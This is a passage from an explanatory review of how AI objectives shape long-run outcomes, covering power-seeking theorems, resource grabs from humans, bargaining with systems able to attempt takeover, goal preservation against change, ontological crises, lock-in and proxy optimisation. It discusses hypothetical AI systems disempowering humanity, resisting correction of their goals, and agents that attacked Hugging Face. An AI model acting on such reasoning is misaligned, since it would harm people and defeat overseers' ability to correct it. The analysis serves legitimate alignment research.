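An extra unit for humans now adds 10/h, while an extra unit for the other aims always adds 1. The system therefore leaves h = 10 for any R of at least 10. A "capped" objective is the same except that the second term stops rising at 500, because the system has no use for more than 500 units of its own.

| Total resources R | Left to humans: proportional | Left to humans: fixed allowance | Left to humans: capped |
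|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 (1%) | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) | 500 (50%) |
| 1 billion | 10 million (1%) | 10 (one part in 100 million) | 999,999,500 (nearly all) |

At R = 1,000, the proportional objective and the fixed allowance produce the same division, with ten units for humans. At R = 20, the fixed-allowance system leaves humans fifty times as much as the proportional one, and at R = one billion it leaves them a millionth as much. An observer who tested both systems at a small scale would therefore rank them in the wrong order. How bad the fixed allowance is depends on the standard of value. Humans still have their ten units at R = one billion, which may satisfy someone who cares only that people stay comfortable, but not someone who hoped that humanity would settle other galaxies.

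A system that needs only 500 units may not stop at 500, even though the capped objective looks safest. If its objective is to make as sure as possible that the museum stays at 20 °C, every additional guard, spare generator and backup computer raises the probability a little. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) mentions a similar problem with agents that accept any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. One such plan is to build another powerful agent that does maximise.

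### Time and place

An objective may count later results for less than earlier ones. If each year has 90% of the weight of the year before, a unit of value a century from now counts for about 1/38,000 of a unit today. Even with a discount of only 0.1% a year, results 10,000 years away count for about 1/22,000 as much as results today. Growth can outweigh the discount. If invested resources grow by 15% a year, a system with the 10% discount does better by investing everything and delaying its spending until growth slows.

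A system that discounts steeply does not aim at any particular far future, but it can still affect the far future, for example by cutting down an ancient forest for this year's profit.

Objectives that concern only one place have a similar problem. A system whose objective covers only the condition of Iceland ranks two universes equally if they differ only outside Iceland. It may still have reason to take metal, energy and computers from elsewhere, because they could help it keep Iceland as the objective requires and nothing in the objective counts against taking them. A designer who wanted the system's effects to stay in Iceland would have to make the objective penalize changes elsewhere.

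### Conduct and risk

Some objectives rate states of the world, while others rate ways of acting. A system that aims for a world with as few lies as possible will tell one lie to prevent two, and its objective is fully met if nobody is left to speak. A system that follows a rule against lying won't tell one lie even to prevent a thousand, but the rule alone doesn't favour any final state. The final state depends on the system's other goals and on which actions the rule leaves open, as it does with most of the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI give their models. A ban on lying has little effect on the final state if the system can reach the same one by keeping quiet.

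A system's attitude to risk matters when it can gamble with its resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a system that prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A risk-neutral system would take the gamble, which has an expected value of $50.

Over a long future, a system's attitude to risk can decide whether anything it values exists at all. Suppose a system can repeatedly bet any share of its resources, with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. A risk-neutral system bets everything each time. After 20 rounds its expected resources are 38 times what it started with, but the chance that it has anything left is about 1 in 27,000. A system whose utility is the logarithm of its resources bets a fifth of them each time, and typically ends up with about one and a half times its starting amount.

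### Why different goals may share a route

Two systems with opposite plans for the universe might both spend their first thousand years building solar panels, because energy helps with almost any final goal. So do money, computing power, information and staying in operation. These are called convergent instrumental goals. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable systems would seek such things because they are so widely useful, and Bostrom later called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis.

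Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the argument with a universe divided into regions. An agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state, and it can use resources from one region in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent is indifferent to a region, every optimal strategy takes resources from it, provided that doing so yields more resources than it uses and that those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach. If the agent does care about the region, the same holds whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states.

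In their example, the Bit Universe, each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, though 1s in some regions may count for more than in others. Suppose people live in a region, 1010, that the agent doesn't care about, and the only other region is 0000. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to turn the other two into 1s. Burning all four of the people's bits lets it turn all four of its own into 1s, so it burns them.

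Now suppose a 1 in the people's region counts twice as much as a 1 elsewhere. The agent protects the region and turns it into 1111. The people had arranged it as 1010, so they still don't get what they wanted. Giving a region high weight protects the people there only if the agent also values the right things about it.

Some critics argued that a powerful system would leave humanity alone because space contains far more energy than Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the system would still have reason to take Earth's resources if they yielded more than it used to collect them. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, so they find it implausible that a superintelligent machine would not consider this worth collecting. Their model assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, and they acknowledge that it cannot show when a system with limited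 abilities would start to behave this way.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead examines what would be optimal under most objectives. It uses Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. It defines a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

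To define "most", Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three states, any of which it can settle in. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. Similarly, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive in the video game Pac-Man, because dying leads to a single final screen and surviving leaves thousands of possibilities open.

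This result depends on how much the agent discounts future reward. An agent that cares only about its next reward gains nothing by keeping later options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with very little discounting tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

### Objections to the power-seeking argument

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that power-seeking theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. Power can be useful for an agent's goal without the agent pursuing power, and an agent can pursue some power without seeking enough to disempower everyone else permanently. For example, Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of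 others.

He points out that in the Bit Universe, the weight on the human region is an input that designers could set high. The agent would then move resources into the region instead of out of it. This is a fair reply to the claim that the region is bound to lose its resources, but designers would also have to specify correctly what is valuable there, as the change from 1010 to 1111 shows.

Thorstad objects to Turner and colleagues' theorem by proposing to replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room has three, shuffling the rewards makes Dreamland the best choice 97% of the time. Thorstad argues that this is a problem for the theorem whether or not a sophisticated agent would enter Dreamland. If the agent would regard all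 the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. If it would enter, designers have an easy way to retire it.

The objection shows that counting fails as a method of forecasting. The number of states in an environment depends partly on how it is described, and neither designers nor training algorithms assign rewards by shuffling. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values favour something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect harm. However, counting isn't needed to show that resources can be useful to a system. The fixed-allowance system gains from every additional unit because of the form of its objective, whether or not that form is common.

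It therefore matters what kind of objective training is likely to produce. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that slightly wrong goals would not be enough for catastrophe. A system might have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss. Suppose an objective counts human disempowerment as a loss of a million units and each star the system controls as a gain of one unit. The system will disempower humans to gain two million stars, but not to gain a thousand.

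Thorstad doubts that developers would build such a system, because language models understand moral reasons. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong. Its answer is good evidence that it understood the problem, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do with real power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably also have explained why breaking into another company's systems is wrong. Their attack was still very far from an attempt to disempower humanity, and Thorstad is right that no known case of a misgeneralised goal comes close to one.

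### How much power-seeking predicts

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a weaker version of the thesis. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, and measures their power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that they can choose from. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, no agent does worse by choosing it, and some do better. Survival roughly fits this description, since an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing. So does free information, since an agent can ignore it. If the wider position also extends the range in every direction, as more money or energy might, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers it and would accept some risk to get it.

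Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof holds for three or more outcomes, and an example with four shows why. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

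An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers to rule that outcome out, because raising another outcome's probability to 1/2 would still leave a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability to 1/2, because ruling out a different outcome would give the one it likes only a 1/3 chance. We can't say which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing how common each kind of goal is.

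The thesis therefore predicts most when a system has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For most goals, having that power is better than almost any alternative. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many strong actors, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out other things an agent might want. Tarsney also notes that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself. If we knew nothing about the agent, it would be just as likely to like power-seeking as to dislike it, but developers can try to train in the dislike.

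None of this settles what a system would do once it had power. The final state might be a galaxy full of flourishing people or of paperclips.

### Systems that do not act alone

When several actors have power, no single objective determines the final state. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades with others as long as trade brings in more than force would. Suppose one system wants to maximize paperclips and another wants to maximize staples. If they fought, the paperclip system would have a 70% chance of winning everything, but the war would destroy a fifth of all resources. The paperclip system can expect 56% of the original total from fighting, and the staple system can expect 24%. Both do better with any peaceful division that gives the paperclip system between 56% and 76%. If they agree on one, the universe ends up with both paperclips and staples.

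Such a bargain protects the weaker side only to the extent that it could win a war or do damage in one. If the paperclip system had a 99.9% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 0.1% of resources, it would offer the other side at most about 0.2% of them. A system that much stronger than humans would offer them little out of self-interest.

They could do much better if the stronger system's objective had steeply diminishing returns. Forethought considers a system that gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral, humans have to offer it more than half of all resources to keep it from trying, and it may not believe such an offer. Suppose instead that its utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1 however rich it becomes. An attempt at takeover then has an expected utility of about 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51% chance that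 humans will pay a promised sum of x dollars, accepting the offer has an expected utility of

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

This exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. A system whose risk aversion is 10,000 times weaker would accept about $3.94 million, still a negligible fraction of the universe.

The plan has two limits. If a system is almost certain it can take over, no promise of payment can be more reliable than a takeover, so it has no reason to accept the offer. Developers would also have to train this attitude to risk into a system whose other goals they had failed to control. Forethought is cautiously optimistic about the training, because a wide range of attitudes would be enough and developers can accurately reward choices between gambles.

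Objectives that differ in other ways can also make agreement easier. If people mainly want a healthy Earth and a system mainly wants distant galaxies, both can have almost everything they want. But two systems that each want to turn all matter into their own product have to divide it. An agreement also has to survive changes in power. If a system has an even chance of winning today but expects to be nearly certain of winning in ten years, it has a reason to sign now and break its promise later unless something prevents it.

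One actor can gain power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the order without having taken it from the others. But when actors want different things and won't defer to one another, one can be sure of getting its outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

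Competition can influence the final state even without a fight. Suppose two systems start equal. One invests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends some of its resources directly on its objective and grows by 7%. After 200 years, the first is about 250 times as large as the second, and its objective has far more influence over what happens next. This favours patience more than any particular final goal, because a system that aims for flourishing people and one that aims for paperclips can both invest now and spend later. But it works against objectives that require spending now, such as caring for people who are already alive.

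Other actors may give a system a reason to change its objective. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like those of humans or greater, might modify its own utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises or resisting blackmail. For example, rivals who could see that a system valued promise-keeping for its own sake might offer it deals that they would refuse to a system that kept promises only when doing so benefited it. If others can at least partly observe the utility function, as this argument requires, the final state may reflect an objective that the system adopted to satisfy its rivals rather than the one its training produced.

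## Whether the objective stays the same as the system learns and reflects

A system that acts for decades will learn things its designers did not know. It may also reflect, which means examining and revising its own goals. If either process changes its objective, the final state will depend on the later objective, so a prediction based on an accurate account of the current one could be wrong.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

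Suppose a superintelligent maker of paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains that the system has to judge by its current goal, so it compares how many paperclips each choice would produce. Keeping the goal almost always produces more. The same reasoning applies to nearly any final goal, which is why Omohundro and Bostrom count goal preservation among the convergent instrumental goals.

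Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalise this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of doing so and evaluates the future with its current utility function. An agent that doesn't anticipate the consequences might change its goal by accident, for example while rewriting its code to run faster.

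An agent has a reason to change its goal if it evaluates the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Suppose it expects to make a million paperclips, for a utility of a million, but could give itself a function that assigns a billion to every possible world. It would prefer the new function, and would then have no reason to make paperclips. An agent that evaluates the future with its current function would expect few paperclips after the change, so it would keep its goal.

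The argument is also weaker for agents with several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying in operation may help with one of an agent's goals but not with all of them taken together. The same problem arises for goal preservation. A system that combines all its goals into one weighted sum has a reason to protect that sum. But a system that pursues different goals in different circumstances might gain access to its own code while only its work-related goals are active, and those goals could give it a reason to delete the ones that interrupt its work.

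Some goals are about which goals to have. A system that most wants to have goals its overseers would approve of has a reason to accept their corrections. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, considers a powerful mind that a human can modify at will. The human partly determines the effects of such a mind by deciding which of its goals survive.

Other agents can also give a system reason to change its goal, as Miller and colleagues argued about promise-keeping. A threat could also do this. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip factory unless the paperclip system adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, obeying might lead to more paperclips than refusing.

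All of this concerns agents that control their own modification, whereas a training algorithm changes the weights of today's language models without requiring their consent.

### When the concepts change

A goal refers to things in a model of the world, and learning can replace that model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal now refers to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

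His worked example is much simpler. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. Its utility function assigns a number to each cell in the old four-cell model, but to none of the cells in the new five-cell model.

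De Blanc's method looks for a map from the new cells to the old ones. A program starts with a random map and gradually adjusts it to make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible, both for where each step leads and for what the sensors report. Each new cell then gets the utility of the old cell it corresponds to, or an average if it corresponds partly to two. The table shows the best map from ten runs. Its last column applies the same map to a different goal, which is to stand in the second cell from the left.

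| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Second or third, about 50% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Third | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The original goal seems to survive because the agent walks to the new right end, but that goal fits another cell equally well. The right end of the old corridor was also the cell three steps from the left end, and in the new corridor these are different cells. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, the agent might stop one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected. His method picks the end because the sensors can detect it, which is a sensible reason but comes from the method rather than the old goal.

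The second goal requires another choice, because the old goal had no rule for a place that is half one cell and half another. The map makes the middle cell worth half as much as the second cell, but a different method could make it worth the same as the second cell or nothing. The program also found several maps that no small adjustment would improve, so an agent that stopped at a worse one could end up with a different goal. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

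*Ontology identification*, a page on this problem in AI alignment, gives an example from physics. Programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei tell an AI to make as much diamond as possible, measured as the number of carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. In the AI's model, a carbon atom is a basic object with no parts. The AI then discovers that the world consists of protons, neutrons and electrons. Read literally, its goal now refers to objects that do not exist, so by that definition every possible future contains zero diamond.

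If the AI can consider only worlds whose smallest parts are atoms, it will explain its experimental results by supposing that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating nuclear physics. It will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside the simulation, and nobody can say what it would do in our world.

A more sensible AI would look for whatever corresponds to carbon in the new model. Nuclei with six protons form the same bonds that carbon atoms did, so it could redefine carbon as any such nucleus. But most of these nuclei have six neutrons, and some, called carbon-14, have eight. Carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier. The old goal was defined in terms of only one kind of carbon, so it doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts. A related page, *diamond maximizer*, stipulates that any number of neutrons will do, which its writer could specify only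 because they already knew about neutrons.

Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon hardly matters for diamonds, because only about one carbon atom in a trillion on Earth is carbon-14. Borderline cases matter far more for a word like "person". *Ontology identification* compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees, which have many but not all of people's mental abilities. A system that maximised the number of persons would have a reason to make whichever kind took the fewest resources. If its new definition included minds with a tenth of the usual parts, it might fill the universe with them, and a borderline case that is rare today would become typical.

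An AI could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its sensor readings, which would stay in its model whatever it learned about their causes. But an AI whose goal was to make its camera show diamonds could achieve it by showing the camera pictures of diamonds. The AI could instead ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but only if it could still identify the programmers. If it had defined programmers as things made of basic carbon atoms, and then learned that carbon atoms are not basic, its new model would contain no programmers either.

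In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) describes an AI that aims to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven, so it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. Its goal can't be translated into the new model because souls, unlike carbon, have no close counterpart there. The AI might become indifferent to everything or keep promoting compassion for its own sake, but its old goal gives no basis for either.

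Tegmark also argues from human experience. People often abandon their childhood goals as they grow wiser, and they use contraceptives although evolution shaped them to reproduce. But as Tegmark himself says, people feel loyal to their emotional preferences and never adopted their genes' goal. Contraception therefore shows that an optimising process can fail to instil its criterion, as training did with the CoinRun agent, not that an agent gives up a final goal once it understands where the goal came from. People who change their childhood goals are better evidence for that, although they can't edit or protect their goals the way a machine might.

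Tegmark concludes that nobody has found a final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable. Goals stated in purely physical terms, such as maximising entropy or computing capacity, would stay well defined however much an AI learned, but none of them guarantees that humans survive. His standard is high. The everyday concept of a chair barely changed when physicists discovered quantum mechanics, and a goal about human welfare might survive new physics in the same way, though without the guarantee that Tegmark wants.

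### Merging many values into few

Goals can also change when a system simplifies them. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they made Newton's mechanics a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose adherents start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare, even where that conflicts with some of those intuitions.

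According to Ngo, an agent doing this trades simplicity against preserving its existing values and goals, which he calls conservatism. He suspects that an AI's early values will include some that people approve of, such as obedience, and others that they reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy. Obedience might merge with human morality into the goal of doing what the human would have wanted in an idealised setting, or with appearing trustworthy into the goal of getting high reward. The system's behaviour before the merger might give little sign of which will happen.

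Merging values also requires weighting them. In *Machines learning values*, the philosopher Petersen (2020) uses the example of the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who once had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen imagines that Raiffa scored Harvard 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Raiffa could therefore care about the same three things in both cases and still make opposite choices because he weighted them differently.

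It is unclear how strong the pressure to merge values would be. An agent with two conflicting values can act on whichever is stronger at the time, as people often do, and few people try to derive their taste in food from a single principle. Ngo expects early AGIs to be more conservative than humans about merging values, because artificial networks can be larger than brains and learn from more data, so they have less need for simplicity. He also describes the opposite process, in which values become narrower. An AI that values resources in general, but is trained only on tasks where money is the only resource, might end up valuing only money.

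These doubts count against the idea that a system would simplify its goals until it wanted to fill the universe with some tiny molecular shape. Ngo points out that an agent that valued its existing goals would resist such a drastic change, and that "human flourishing" may also be a fairly simple concept for a mind that models the world at many scales.

### Whether a system can learn its final values

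Petersen also examines an argument that no system could learn its final values. The argument is that learning means correcting something against a standard. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen because keeping it usually led to wins, but it would sacrifice the queen whenever that led to a win. If a system corrected a supposedly final goal in the same way, the standard would be the real final goal, and the goal it corrected would have been instrumental.

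Petersen replies that a system can make an abstract final goal more specific. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, starts out hoarding money and ends up spreading cheer. We could say that he replaced one final goal with another, or that he always wanted happiness and learned what it consisted of. Petersen suggests that an agent specifies such a goal by seeking coherence, adjusting its beliefs and aims until they fit together as well as possible. Any of them can be revised in the process.

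The argument limits what a system could achieve by reflection, but it does not cover other causes of change. Petersen excludes damage from cosmic rays or a hammer because such damage is not learning. Further training by developers would also change a system's goals, according to a standard the system need not share. And if coherence guides reflection, two systems with the same vague goal could specify it differently because they started with different beliefs.

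Benson-Tilsen asks what carries a mind's purposes, by which he means the smallest set of parts that makes a stated goal take effect in the world. Watching what a mind changes about itself helps to rule parts out. For example, an agent might replace its decision-making method with one that better serves its utility function. The old method helped to choose the new one, but it can't be what carries the goal from then on.

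He later revised his view of ontological crises. An agent whose concepts have changed might interpret its past behaviour as pursuing some goal, and then adopt that goal. At first he treated the rules for doing this as part of what builds a mind's goals, but he came to think they belong to the goals themselves. He adds that if applying the rules takes the whole mind, the idea of a separate part that states the goal may be confused. In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), he argues that human values are spread out like this, so caring about a friend is not a single piece of brain matter, concept or plan. A mind like that can't preserve its goals by protecting one part from change while the rest learns.

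### Where long conversations between models end

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, offers some evidence of drift in a real system. Researchers connected two copies of the model and let them talk with little or no instruction. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the copies nearly always discussed consciousness, then moved on to profuse gratitude and spiritual themes. Many conversations ended in Sanskrit, emoji or almost empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state the conversations tended to reach from many starting points, and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role, including harmful ones.

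A small bias could produce such an end state without the model examining its goals. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the message before it, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening message. The conversations also left the model's weights unchanged, so each new one started from the same place. The conversations are therefore poor evidence that the model had a final goal of cosmic unity, or that it would choose such a future if it could.

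They are better evidence about one way reflection could go wrong. A language model that thinks at length reads its own earlier text, much as the copies read each other's, so a slight bias could accumulate in the same way. Someone who checked only the first few steps might see nothing unusual. A more direct test would be to ask models to discuss their goals at length and then check whether their choices in unrelated tasks had changed. Developers would have to repeat the test for each new model, because different training could lead to a different end state or to none.

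### Fixing goals for a very long time

Drift matters less if whoever holds power can stop it. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. By their definition, a feature of the future becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply, even if the feature appears only much later.

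Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could lock in a constitution. That power would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, give it command of police and military machines, and store copies of its weights in several places. Later versions of the AGI would learn and might drift, so the power would occasionally reload the original to check them. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

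Other technologies would remove some of the usual causes of change. Rulers who never died would not need successors, and people who could design the next generation could choose its values. Someone who could edit their own preferences might choose to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey. Such arrangements might face fewer outside shocks once inventors had little left to discover or a single power had no rivals.

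Temporary control could become permanent. Forethought imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to become secure for another 20, and then uses those 20 years to become secure for another 40. Whether its control lasts forever depends on how quickly the risk of losing it falls from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages and no chance of lasting forever. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each stage, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

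Forethought expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's expected value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. It argues that people would try to lock in their values because a group can better promote whatever it values by staying in power. This closely resembles the argument for goal preservation.

A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a Forethought post on the same subject, objected that self-modification and the design of new beings would make values less stable. Either effect seems possible, because the same tools would let people keep their preferences fixed or change them faster than ever. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of its author's case for the importance of this century, because no in-depth technical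 report supported his discussion of it. Riedel, whose informal notes he cited, later co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*.

Exact copies would not solve the problem of changing concepts either. A constitution that protects "persons" would eventually have to apply to beings its writers never imagined. The original AGI, reloaded after a thousand years, would have to learn about those beings before it could rule on them, and its ruling could depend on how it interpreted the old word. Forethought also counts a procedure for revising values as something people could lock in. A government that wanted to leave room for moral progress might therefore fix only the procedure, but any mistake in it could then last as long as the government did.

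## How small errors in the objective change the outcome

Developers are unlikely to give a system exactly the objective they intend, so it matters a great deal how much value would be lost if the objective were almost correct. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the loss could be nearly total, because a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

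One of his examples is a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't get bored by repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they reflect anything real, so it would feel that it had made a great discovery without ever making one.

Yudkowsky thinks more than one omission would be fatal by itself, but he doesn't think every omission would be. A critic may reply that any intelligent mind would get bored, because trying new things is useful. Yudkowsky answers that usefulness justifies only enough exploration to find a good option, after which most maximisers would stay with it. That is a good answer about boredom, but the essay gives no general account of which errors ruin a future and which make it a little worse. Several formal models address this question.

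### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) represents the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute people care about. Human utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The system receives a proxy for this utility that rises with some attributes and does not depend on the others.

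Their first result is that if the system settles into a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the system could score higher by lowering an ignored attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one it counts.

Their example is a program that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality into the proxy because these are easier to measure. The table shows one path the program could take if no attribute can fall below zero.

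| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Halfway along this path, both the proxy and human utility have risen, so the designers would have good reason to be pleased. But they could not tell from the proxy that human utility is about to fall.

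The second result gives a condition under which optimising a proxy can reduce utility without limit. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the states that respect the resource limit and reach at least that level form a compact set. This roughly means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Under this condition, optimising any proxy that ignores an attribute eventually takes utility below any given level, provided that the ignored attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is also necessary for this guarantee. It tends to hold when each attribute matters less the more of it there already is.

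In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first result but doubts that compactness explains why proxies fail. He imagines a world where human utility is the sum of two attributes, happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Given the resource limit he chooses, the system ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. Total utility therefore falls if both attributes started at 3 but rises slightly if both started at 2, even though the compactness condition holds in both cases. The damage is limited because beauty can't fall below zero. The condition also excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, yet proxies can clearly fail when there is such a limit.

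Neth's simpler condition is that some ignored attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's world. If this holds, the first result implies that a system that settles into a final state will leave people worse off than they are now. His example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by making each paper slightly less significant, but any number of papers with no significance would be worse than what it publishes now.

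This condition also helps answer a more basic objection. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It argues that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function, so there is usually no exact "true" objective for a proxy to approximate. Neth's condition only requires people to be able to say that certain worlds would be worse than the present, which they can do without such an objective.

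He also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy could also include every attribute but combine them too simply, or track something that people don't care about but that usually accompanies something they do.

### Passing a test and still ending in the worst state

Cross and colleagues study more general proxies. In their model, researchers train a system until its value function g is close enough to the human value function f by some test. They then deploy it, and its optimising power grows without limit.

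An objective g is η-catastrophic if the expected human value is at or below η in the limit of extreme power, for every starting distribution and every optimiser the system might use. If η is the lowest value that humans give to any state, g is called catastrophic. The definition is demanding because it excludes objectives that ruin the world under some optimisers but not others.

The first case is a finite world where two functions, f and g, each give every state a number from 0 to 1. The test requires f and g to agree on all but a certain share of the states. Cross and colleagues give the example of a system that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

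| State | Human value | System's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system is wrong about one state in four, so it passes any test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the states, and then it crashes the trains. If people rate no state as perfect, one error is enough to cause a bad outcome in a finite world of any size. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a test would have to rule out even a single error among them.

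The result is milder if people rate some states at 1, because the system can't rate the worst state above 1. A catastrophic g then has to underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one. If 100 of the 1,024 settings were perfect, g would need errors on at least 101 of them, or nearly 10%. Fewer errors could still lead to a crash, because if g rates both the crash and the perfect settings at 1, the result depends on how the optimiser breaks ties.

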